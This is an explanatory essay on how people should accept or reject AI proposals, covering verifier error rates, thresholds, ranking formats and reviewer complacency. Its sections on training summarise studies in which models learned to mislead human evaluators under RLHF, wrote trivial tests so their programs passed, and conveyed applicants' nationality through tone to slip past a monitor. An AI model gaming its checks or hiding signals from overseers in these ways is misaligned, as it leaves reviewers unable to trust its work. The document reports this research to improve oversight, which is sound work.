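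These models are old, but later work supports the main finding. Iyengar repeated part of the analysis with 17 models and found that stronger models' wrong programs passed the original tests *more* often, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong, because weak models write so many more wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests pass every right program. At the pass rates above, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The earlier example of a team that switched to a better model followed the same pattern.

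In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed to pass an automatic verifier, then had human experts re-examine a sample of the passing answers. The experts judged 28% wrong when a pass took two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models that re-examined the answers also found more errors after more attempts, but they reported far fewer than the experts did. For passes that took five to eight attempts, one model judged 24% wrong and the other 13%. A team that audits its verifier with another model may therefore underestimate how many passing answers are wrong.

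In the simulations in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), where many tasks shared a fixed number of tries, false passes sometimes raised the number of problems truly solved. They stopped the system from wasting tries on hard problems, which left more for the others. This happened only at intermediate budgets. When tries were plentiful, false passes always lowered the number truly solved.

### Choosing the threshold and the number of tries

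The first thing to settle is what a wrong acceptance costs. Call the benefit of a right acceptance 1, the cost of a wrong one *c*, and the value of the fallback 0. Accepting a proposal that is right with probability *q* is worth *q* − *c*(1 − *q*) on average, so it pays only if

*q* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

If a bad patch does as much harm as a good one does good, a proposal needs to be more than 50% likely to be right. If the harm is four times the good, the threshold is 80%. Another try is worth allowing as long as the proposals accepted on that try would also meet the threshold. In the example, proposals accepted on the first, second and third try are right 53%, 51% and 48% of the time. With *c* = 1 the team should stop after two tries, and with *c* = 2 it shouldn't use the system at all.

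A stricter check can help more than you might expect. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for requiring several independent checks to pass. With *k* checks like the one above, the wrong share of accepted proposals is

(1 − *p*)*f*ᵏ / (*pt*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)*f*ᵏ)

Two such checks together pass 81% of right proposals and only 1% of wrong ones. With up to ten tries on each of the same 1,000 tasks, the team accepts 538 proposals, of which 475 (88%) are right, compared with 384 right results with one check. Although the second check rejects more right proposals, the team accepts more of them overall because a false pass ends the search on a task that a later try might have solved. With only one try per task, the second check reduces the right results from 99 to 89, although it also removes nearly all the wrong ones.

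Iyengar found the same pattern with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, using a language model to estimate the probability that each patch was correct. When the agent had a single attempt, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again. The best policy used no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more. But the benchmark scores a wrong patch the same as a missing one, so a team whose customers would suffer from a wrong patch might sensibly filter single attempts too.

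This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, but model judges' mistakes are often correlated. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more, so among many candidates the extra verdicts slightly lowered the share of accepted answers that were right. On a set of science questions, the same procedure raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, with the largest gain when there were many candidates.

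If a checker gives a score, the team also has to choose a cut-off, and should choose it again when the proposing model changes. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model using 19 reward models. At a fixed cut-off, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19. After Iyengar reset the cut-off for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, this held for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong. Pass-or-fail tests have no cut-off to adjust, so a team has to write harder tests instead.

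Collecting several proposals and taking the one with the highest score doesn't reliably beat a cut-off either. In Iyengar's analysis, choosing by the combined score from Weaver, the system that pools many weak checkers, gave right answers on 86–93% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On the science questions it was right about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge's verdict.

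Iyengar proposes fitting the formula to a small batch of tasks with known answers, then choosing the models, number of tries and strictness that it predicts will do best. Across the settings tested, the best version of this method came within 0.65 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as "use the strongest model" or "always verify as much as possible", lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. A software team could do something similar with the 200 patches it collected to test its reviewer.

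It also helps to know which tasks are hard. In the example with *c* = 2, the team needs proposals that are 67% likely to be right. Proposals for the easy tasks alone are 69% likely to be right, however many tries the team allows, but proposals for the mixture fall short. So if the team can sort its bugs by difficulty, say from the model's record on similar ones, using the system on the easy ones becomes slightly worthwhile.

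In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) works out where an extra try helps most when checking is perfect. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* tries fail and the next one succeeds is *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ, which is highest when *p* = 1/(*k* + 1). After nine failures, the tenth try helps most on tasks the model gets right one time in ten. It helps little on hopeless tasks or on easy ones, which an earlier try would almost certainly have solved. Yet at least 13 of the 221 papers Bae surveyed give the hardest tasks the most attempts.

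On the hardest set of problems in Bae's experiments, using a related model's past success rates to choose where to try next raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. That gain nearly disappeared once the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers. A team with limited time should probably improve its verifier before working on how to allocate tries.

### A proposer with its own aims

The arithmetic so far treats proposals as random draws. A proposer may instead look at many options and show the acceptor the one that suits the proposer best. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, asked how much an acceptor loses in that situation. Their examples are a company's management that asks a division for a plan, and a regulator that reviews a merger which the merging companies have designed. The process has three steps:

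1. The acceptor announces a minimum value and commits to refusing anything below it.
2. The proposer examines *n* options. Each is an independent random draw with a value *x* to the acceptor and a possibly unrelated value *y* to the proposer.
3. The proposer shows one option. The acceptor sees its value *x* and accepts it if it meets the minimum. Otherwise both sides get nothing.

Neither side pays the other. The comparison is with an acceptor who examines the same *n* options herself and takes the best.

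Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that she can always secure at least half of that expected value, whatever the proposer wants. She sets the minimum at the median of the best of *n* draws, the value that the best option exceeds half the time. (If some values occur with positive probability, she may also have to choose carefully whether an option exactly at the minimum counts.)

Half the time, at least one option clears the acceptor's minimum, *θ*. The proposer then does better by showing an acceptable option than by getting nothing, so the acceptor receives at least *θ*, which contributes *θ*/2 to her average. For any single option, all the others fall short at least half the time. If that option then clears the minimum, the proposer has to offer it, so the acceptor also collects, on average, at least half of each option's excess over *θ*. Together, these two contributions are at least half the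 expected value of the best option.

Suppose a model looks at three applicants, each worth between 0 and 100 points to the manager, with all values equally likely. The best of three is worth 75 on average. Suppose also that the model's interests are exactly opposed to hers, so it always shows the worst applicant it can get her to accept:

| The manager's rule | Average value to her | Share of the 75 points |
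|---|---|---|
| Accept anyone | 25 | 33% |
| Accept at 50 or above | 61 | 81% |
| Accept at 79 or above (the median rule) | 44 | 59% |

The median rule still guarantees one half, but a lower minimum does much better here. The median rule works for every distribution of values and every set of aims, but someone who knows more about the options can often improve on it. For example, if the two sides' values are independent and vary continuously, a suitable minimum guarantees 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. If the acceptor can also see how much the proposer gains from each option, she can set a higher minimum for the options that benefit the proposer most, and the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of options grows.

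To use the median rule, the acceptor has to know how many options the proposer examined and how such options usually vary, but not what the proposer wants. That is encouraging for anyone working with a model whose aims are unclear, although several of the rule's assumptions fail for AI proposers.

The theory's most serious failure is its assumption that the acceptor sees the true value of a proposal, when a real acceptor sees a test result or an application. If a verifier passes 10% of wrong patches, a model that privately writes 20 different wrong ones has an 88% chance of finding one that passes, provided the false passes are independent. The minimum and the guarantee then apply only to how good a proposal appears.

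The theory also assumes that the set of options is fixed before the proposer chooses among them, but training changes which proposals a model produces and can shift them towards whatever passes. The draws may not be independent, since one model's patches often share the same misunderstanding of a bug. The acceptor may not know *n*, because she doesn't see the attempts a coding agent discards. If the agent looks at fewer options than she assumed, the median rule sets the minimum too high and she will often get nothing.

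Committing to a threshold is easier with software than in most organisations. The median rule requires the manager to refuse an applicant worth 70, which she probably won't do if her budget is about to lapse. A proposer that expects her to give in can ignore her minimum. A program can reliably refuse every patch below a fixed score, as long as nobody overrides it on the day of the release.

### Training on approval

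Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. This rewards the model for having its answers accepted, so it can improve its score either by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more acceptable.

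Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured both effects in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and paid people to judge the results. The 35 evaluators who judged answers had three minutes for each. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each, and could run the code and write their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

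Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. Wen and colleagues then looked at questions that a model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings from a chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
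| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests than before. The trained models, which nobody had asked to mislead, invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The models' programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests instead of following the logic, and many wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

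In the worked example, a similar change would raise the pass rate for wrong proposals from 10% to about 16%. With one try per task, the team would accept 241 proposals instead of 188. The number of right ones would stay at 99, so the share of accepted proposals that were right would fall from 53% to 41%. Training on approval is therefore another possible cause of a sudden rise in accepted patches.

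The models in that experiment had about seven billion parameters and were much less capable than current ones, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a senior engineer would do when reviewing a patch from a 2026 model, but the proposer has the same incentive wherever approval determines its reward.

Rao and colleagues later found a related problem with automatic checkers. They studied a common method in which a model attempts each question several times, then trains on pairs of one passing and one failing answer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising the number of attempts from 2 to 16 tripled the number of training pairs, but the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell slightly, from 21.7 to 20.7. They attribute this partly to lucky guesses that passed despite broken reasoning. Their alternative allows two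 attempts and, if both fail, shows the model the known answer and has it correct one of them. This method scored 22.2 and took about a fifth of the time.

Current models are also very persuasive when someone asks them to be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which AI systems or humans tried to persuade a total of nearly 7,000 people. AI moved people's opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win cash prizes. It was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a charity.

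These people were forming opinions and had no test to run or code to read, so the result doesn't show that a reviewer would accept a broken patch. It does suggest that a reviewer shouldn't rely on being hard to persuade. A team could also limit how much a model may write in support of its own patch. The debating AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the human debaters' 54, and answered almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Nobody in these experiments tested such a limit on code review.

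### Training proposals to be checkable

One remedy is to reward the model for answers that a weaker checker can verify, while training the checker to resist deception. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored them. In the main runs the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing in its original training. Each round went as follows:

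1. The verifier trained on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds and learned to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover received instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earned a reward for solutions that were right and convinced the verifier. A sneaky one earned it for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, went into the verifier's training for the next round.

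The aim was a prover whose correct solutions pass verification and a verifier that no prover of the same kind can fool. The second condition approximates soundness, but covers only attacks that someone has tried.

Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover solved more problems. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds, though no person had taken part in the training. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and the contractors caught fewer of them, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study may have had design flaws.

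Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors got slower and less accurate at judging them. The helpful prover's solutions stayed readable, but it solved fewer problems. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax" and suggest that a company might avoid some of it by having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution for the reader.

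When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, by the end of each round most of its solutions were wrong but scored well. Retraining the verifier on these solutions usually delayed this collapse in the next round, but the researchers found no clear sign that the solutions became easier for people to judge. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than in the main runs, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

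The method's main limitation is that it needs known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a convincing solution should get the helpful reward or the sneaky one. A software team can use its old bugs as something close to known answers, but a company that hires twenty people a year has no equivalent. Kirchner and colleagues tested the method on only one fairly easy kind of mathematics, so it is unclear how well it would work for software patches.

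### Rewarding foreseen merit

A second remedy addresses a proposer that sets up its own approval in advance. For example, a coding model might write weak tests in one step so that its patch passes them in the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that come later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, remove that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods score an action differently:

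- ordinary training uses the reward now plus the expected rewards of all later steps;
- MONA uses the reward now plus an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be.

The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as sensible beforehand. It gains nothing from a step whose benefit appears only in a later score.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to solve it. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the program's score depended on passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. Its measured score rose, but a separate set of good tests showed that its programs were poor. With MONA, the measured score was lower and the programs were better, although both methods scored the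 tests and programs in the same way.

In another experiment, which is close to hiring, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the "correct" decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone, which the monitor didn't detect. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and made its decisions accordingly. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

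The overseer's judgement must not depend on what happens afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of the rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made, the model learned to encode nationality in the application for that copy, and the problem returned.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues mention AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled Go experts until its value became clear later in the game. They introduce the method for future systems whose plans people can't follow, and don't recommend it for current ones. Their experiments used a small Gemini model in two-step tasks and a simple grid game. They told the programming model to start out as a bad programmer so that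 it had room to improve.

The method also relies more on the overseer's judgement, and a model rewarded according to that judgement has an incentive to influence it, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a company trains its shortlisting model on whether an experienced panel finds each shortlist sound, instead of on first-year performance ratings. Training no longer rewards the model for predicting which applicants future raters will favour, but it does reward descriptions that please the panel. The company can reduce that incentive by showing the panel the original applications instead of the model's descriptions.

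## Presenting options to the person who decides

A model that has picked ten applicants can give the manager one name, a ranking, or all ten names in no particular order, with or without reasons. The format affects what she notices about the applicants. The table compares five common formats.

| Format | What the manager can still notice | What she can't see |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Serious faults in that applicant | Whether somebody else is better, and how close the runner-up was |
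| Ranked list | Who the alternatives are, and which ones the model prefers | How large the gaps between places are, unless the list includes scores |
| Unranked set, such as an alphabetical list | The alternatives, and her own first impression of each | The model's preferences |
| Random order | The same, and over many decisions the company can measure how much order matters | The model's preferences, even if its ranking is good |
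| Best case for and against each option | Specific strengths and faults that she can look up | Points the model left out, and whether it had to strain to make either case |

None of these formats shows anything about the 190 applicants the model dropped. Software reviewers usually get the first format by default, because a coding agent normally submits one patch. This works if the tests are good and the reviewer can wait for another patch, but is riskier for someone who handles dozens of requests a day and may start approving them by habit.

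An alphabetical list isn't entirely neutral, since Ms Adams always comes before Mr Young. Random order spreads the advantage of coming first among candidates over many vacancies, but one candidate still has it in each vacancy.

### Separating position from quality

People choose the options at the top of a ranked list more often, but this may be because a decent ranking puts the best options there, not because position itself matters. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) separated the effect of position from that of quality, using data from an experiment at the travel site Expedia. Some people who searched for a hotel saw Expedia's usual ranking, and others saw the hotels in random order. The data covered 166,036 searches over eight months.

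In the random lists, hotels near the top got more clicks, but position did not affect whether people booked a hotel after clicking on it. With Expedia's own ranking, position seemed to affect bookings even after a click, because the hotels near the top suited customers better. Studies that use ordinary rankings therefore tend to overstate the position effect. Earlier estimates of its value, made without random order, were as high as $35. Ursu's average was $2.64 in the dissertation and $1.92 in the 2018 journal version of *The Power of Rankings*.

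Ursu also tested why position matters. Expedia often inserted adverts for unnamed, discounted hotels at certain places in the list, pushing the hotels below them down. People clicked less on a hotel when an advert had pushed it down, although the hotel was no worse. Ursu concludes that position matters because looking further down the list takes effort, not because people take a high place as a sign of quality.

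If hiring works the same way, the main risk for the tenth applicant on the list is that nobody opens the application, and a manager who reads all ten removes most of the position effect. But choosing a colleague is very different from choosing a hotel room. A manager who knows that a model ranked the applicants by suitability also has a reason to treat first place as evidence that the applicant is suitable.

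Random order also has a drawback, since it gives up the benefit of a helpful ranking. In Ursu's simulations, ordering hotels by their estimated value to customers almost doubled the benefit to customers, and at least 40% of that benefit came from having to search less. The loss is small for a manager who can read all ten applications, but it would be large with 200.

A company can measure the effect of position by giving managers the model's ten names in random order. If position had no effect, each place would produce about 10% of the hires. Suppose the first place produces 16%, and produced 40% when managers saw the model's ranking. Position then accounts for about 6 of the 30 extra points, and the other 24 come from the applicants' quality and managers' trust in the ranking. Telling 16% from 10% with any confidence would take at least a hundred vacancies, so a smaller company should record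 which applications managers open, which gives up to ten observations per vacancy.

### What people open in a ranked list of applicants

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, tracked what people clicked on in a list that an AI had supposedly ranked. The 93 participants, most of them psychology students, used a mock dashboard with ten applicants. They had up to ten minutes to choose and rank the best five for a job as head of marketing, and then did the same for a job managing a branch of a psychosocial facility. In each list, the researchers had deliberately placed two applicants too high and one too low, which participants could detect only by opening the applicants' profiles.

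In the first task, 36 participants looked at the top-ranked applicant more often than at any other, compared with the roughly eight expected if they had spread their attention evenly across applicants. In the second task, 20 did. In 31 of the 186 tasks, participants opened no profiles, and all of those selections contained errors.

Participants who divided their attention more evenly chose better, partly because they also looked at more information. The relationship was fairly weak, since evenness and the control variables together explained only about 11% of the variation in the quality of their choices. Participants warned about possible system errors opened more profiles. Telling participants that they were responsible and would have to justify their choices had no clear effect.

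The experiment had no unranked list for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the applicants' scores. Some participants may also have used the first applicant to learn how the dashboard worked, which would help explain why the figure fell from 36 to 20.

### When the recommendation is biased

Malin and colleagues measured attention, while Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured how far a biased model changes whom people choose. They had 528 people in the United States screen applicants in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations, half well paid, such as construction manager, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

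Each scenario worked as follows:

1. The participant read a job description and five résumés. Two qualified candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and served as a check on attention.
2. The participant had four minutes to choose three people to interview.
3. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two from one racial group and one from the other, which showed which group the participant favoured.

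Participants first did this without recommendations. They then did it three more times, in random order, with recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased and severely biased. A severely biased model recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For the well-paid jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | How often participants favoured White candidates |
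|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without recommendations, people showed no significant preference for either group. With moderately biased recommendations, they reproduced the model's bias almost exactly. The share favouring White candidates differed by 81 percentage points between the two severely biased models, which is in effect the flip rate. For poorly paid jobs, the difference was 71 points.

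People who thought little of the model were still influenced by it. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when a severely biased model recommended only non-White candidates. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, choices shifted by only 4% when the bias matched a familiar stereotype, but by 49% when it contradicted the stereotype. Perhaps they discounted only the kind of bias they had learned to expect.

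The researchers also tried an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations. Taking the test before the screening led to an increase of about 13% in the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is a weak basis for a training programme.

Wilson and colleagues simulated the AI recommendations in their experiment, although they based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés. GPT-4o wrote the work histories, and the researchers signalled race through candidates' names and memberships in student and heritage groups. The participants were online volunteers, paid $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and nobody got or lost a job. The researchers discarded 345 scenarios in which a participant chose the unqualified candidate, and others because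 of an error in the recommendations.

The most important limitation for a hiring manager is that the four qualified candidates were about equally good, because the researchers had chosen résumés that other people rated as similar. A participant with four minutes and four good candidates had little to lose by following the model's recommendation. So the experiment shows that a recommendation can sway people's choice between similarly good candidates, but not that people would follow it to a clearly worse one. That is still serious, because the last few candidates on a shortlist are often about equally good, and a small bias repeated over hundreds of vacancies can exclude many people.

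### Recruiters who can search for themselves

Results from a real recruitment firm are more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a model offered the recruiter 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could use this list and then search the database, or ignore the list and only search. The search results left out names, photos and gender. Recruiters contacted about 23 people per vacancy.

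Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by dividing the share of women selected by the share of men selected. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. A ratio of 0.85 means that if recruiters contacted 100 of every 1,000 men in the database, they contacted 85 of every 1,000 women. The averages were:

- 0.699 for the model's top picks, if Jobindex had contacted them automatically;
- 0.813 when recruiters ignored the list and only searched;
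- 0.854 when they looked at the list first and then searched.

In the last group, the candidates recruiters chose from the list had a ratio of 0.791, and those they found afterwards had a ratio of 0.876. So recruiters corrected part of the model's imbalance when choosing from its list, and their choices were more balanced when they could look elsewhere.

It is less clear that seeing the list made recruiters' own searches fairer. Recruiters chose whether to use the list for each vacancy, partly based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed. The model's top picks were also slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.710) than for all vacancies (0.699), which suggests that some of the difference between 0.813 and 0.854 came from the jobs themselves. The list may also have supplied the obvious candidates, more of whom were men, leaving recruiters to search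 among the rest.

The ratio also doesn't measure who was best for the job. It compares women and men across the whole database, and Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired. However, fairer lists got no fewer positive replies from candidates.

These results conflict less with those of Wilson and colleagues than they seem to. The Jobindex recruiters were professionals who didn't see the candidates' names and could add people the model had missed. The online participants had five résumés and four minutes, and couldn't look for other candidates. The ability to add options probably matters most, since the fairest group of candidates at Jobindex was the one recruiters found themselves after using the model's list. But nobody there tested having recruiters search first and see the list afterwards.

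### Sets that usually contain the right answer

A model can offer a set of all the answers it can't confidently rule out, instead of picking one. Work by Straitouri and colleagues suggests that requiring people to choose from such sets can improve their decisions, provided that the sets are well calibrated, meaning that they contain the right answer at the stated rate. The standard way to build them is *conformal prediction*.

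Suppose a program has four modules (login, payments, search and reports), and an engineer has to decide which one contains a bug. The team wants a set that includes the right module 90% of the time. It proceeds as follows:

1. It takes 19 old bugs whose location it knows, and has the model give each module a probability for each bug.
2. For each bug, it writes down the probability that the model gave to the *right* module, and sorts these 19 numbers from lowest to highest. Say the lowest are 0.04, 0.15 and 0.22.
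3. It uses the second lowest, 0.15, as the cut-off.
4. For a new bug, it offers the engineer every module with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives login 0.55, payments 0.25, search 0.12 and reports 0.08, the engineer sees login and payments. If it gives login 0.90, she sees only login. If it gives every module about 0.25, she sees all four. She can therefore judge how uncertain the model is from the number of modules she sees.

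The guarantee holds because, if the new bug is the same sort as the old ones, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places when added to the sorted list. The set misses the right module only if the number falls in one of the two lowest places, which happens 10% of the time. In general, with *n* old cases and an acceptable miss rate of *α*, the cut-off is the *k*th lowest number, where *k* is *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down.

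A poor model can also produce the set, but the set will be larger. Whether it helps depends on the engineer. Suppose she finds the right module 70% of the time on her own. If she has to choose from a set with a 90% guarantee, and picks correctly 85% of the time when the right module is in it, she is right 76.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.85). If she picks correctly only 75% of the time, she is right 67.5% of the time and would do better without the set. Raising the guarantee to 99% would leave out the right module less often, but the sets would be larger and narrow her choice less. The team should try several levels on old bugs and keep the one that gives the best final decisions.

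An engineer may do better if she is forbidden to look outside the model's set of modules. Leaving the set helps only when the right module is missing from it, which happens for just one bug in ten, and people who leave because they feel sure of another answer will often be wrong. The restriction does give the model more real authority, so a team should accept it only while it keeps measuring the results.

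The 90% is also an average, so the set could include the right module for 97% of login bugs but only 40% of the less common bugs in reports. The guarantee no longer holds when new bugs stop resembling the old ones, for example after a major rewrite. In hiring, the guarantee is not possible at all, because the company has no list of past vacancies with the best applicant marked. Without such a list, a model's stated 90% confidence that the best applicant is on the shortlist has no comparable guarantee to support it.

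### Written reasons

Many systems add a paragraph explaining each recommendation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) found that these explanations mostly made people more compliant, even though knowing why the model prefers one candidate should help a manager check the reason.

In a study by researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. One group worked without AI, another saw only the AI's recommendations, and a third also saw written rationales. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. Adding rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions. Evaluators followed the AI more when its rationale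 was persuasive and consistent across the criteria.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a later version of the research, in which the innovations were real entries to a competition run through MIT Solve. The rationales reduced "productive overrides", the researchers' term for an evaluator correctly rejecting bad advice. Evaluators with rationales also turned down more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers attribute this to people reading the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

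The 2025 paper reported that both AI groups did better than people working alone, but the later version, as Wright quotes it, reports an improvement only for recommendations without rationales. Both versions report that the rationales added nothing to quality. The later version measured quality by the expert panel's opinion, though, and an unusual project that the experts liked might still have failed.

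The tilt towards rejection matters because wrong rejections are hard to discover. More judges will see a weak project that gets through, but nobody looks at a rejected one again. MIT Solve has since developed a screening tool with the Harvard and Washington business schools. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes how the tool sorts applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review", with staff having to decide only on the last group. This directs their time to the uncertain cases, but an organisation using such a tool should also have somebody read a random sample of the applications marked "Fail".

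Explanations can also make people more willing to reject an AI's recommendation. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as lenders who received an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. The lenders overrode the AI's recommendation more often when an explanation revealed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Explanations may therefore have to be provided by default to help, because the people who most need them may choose not to see them.

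In the two experiments, Chan's lenders learned something about how the AI reached its prediction and could object to it, while the evaluators at MIT Solve read an argument for a conclusion. A language model can argue equally well for a wrong conclusion. A sentence such as "she has led three similar projects" is useful if it points to the page of the application that lists them, but a manager has nothing to look up for "she shows exceptional leadership potential."

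Giving the best case against an option as well as for it should help for the same reason, provided the manager can check the claims. Otherwise, a model required to find a weakness in every applicant will find a trivial one in the best applicant, and the lists of strengths and weaknesses will look equally long for everyone. The manager can ask for the most serious fault, with its source, and allow "none found" as an answer.

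Designers can also make people think before they see the advice, or require them to engage with it. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), such designs significantly reduce over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and explanation at the start. But they can take more time, and people like them less. A company that introduces one should expect complaints and shouldn't judge it by managers' satisfaction.

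### Choosing a format

The choice depends mainly on how many options the person can examine, and whether anyone has tested the model's preferences against known results.

- If she can read every option, show them in random order and keep the model's ranking back until she has written down her own view. Ten applications are few enough for this.
- If there are too many to read, use the ranking, but let her search outside the list, and add a few options at random from lower down.
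- If there are right answers and a stock of solved cases, as with locating bugs, try a calibrated set. Let people leave it unless a trial shows that they decide better when they can't.
- If a reliable check exists and refusing costs little, one recommendation is enough. For a patch with strong tests, a second patch would mostly add reading, except where the team cares which approach the model took.
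- If the model gives reasons, limit them to facts with a pointer to the source, and put faults next to strengths. Leave out general praise.

The hiring manager should see the ten applications in random order, without names where possible, and write a short note on each before seeing the model's assessment. She should then be able to search the other 190 using her own terms. If she has time for only one of these steps, the search is probably the best choice, because the others can't recover a good applicant the model left out.

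## Keeping human approval from becoming automatic

A good format helps only while the person accepting proposals keeps reading them, and people tend to stop. Suppose a reviewer approves the commands a coding model wants to run, one command in 500 would do damage, and reading a command properly takes 30 seconds. She then spends more than four hours reading carefully for each harmful command she encounters. Skimming is reasonable if the damage typically takes an hour to repair. But it is a serious mistake if one of those harmful commands would delete the customer database, and she may work for months before she discovers this.

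Models also produce more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents write.

Refusing takes more effort than approving. A reviewer can approve a patch with one click, but if she refuses it, she has to explain why and wait for another while the bug stays in the program. When she is right to refuse, nobody notices the damage she prevented. Doctors may also have a legal reason to agree with an AI, apart from what is best for the patient. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that they could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they went against an AI.

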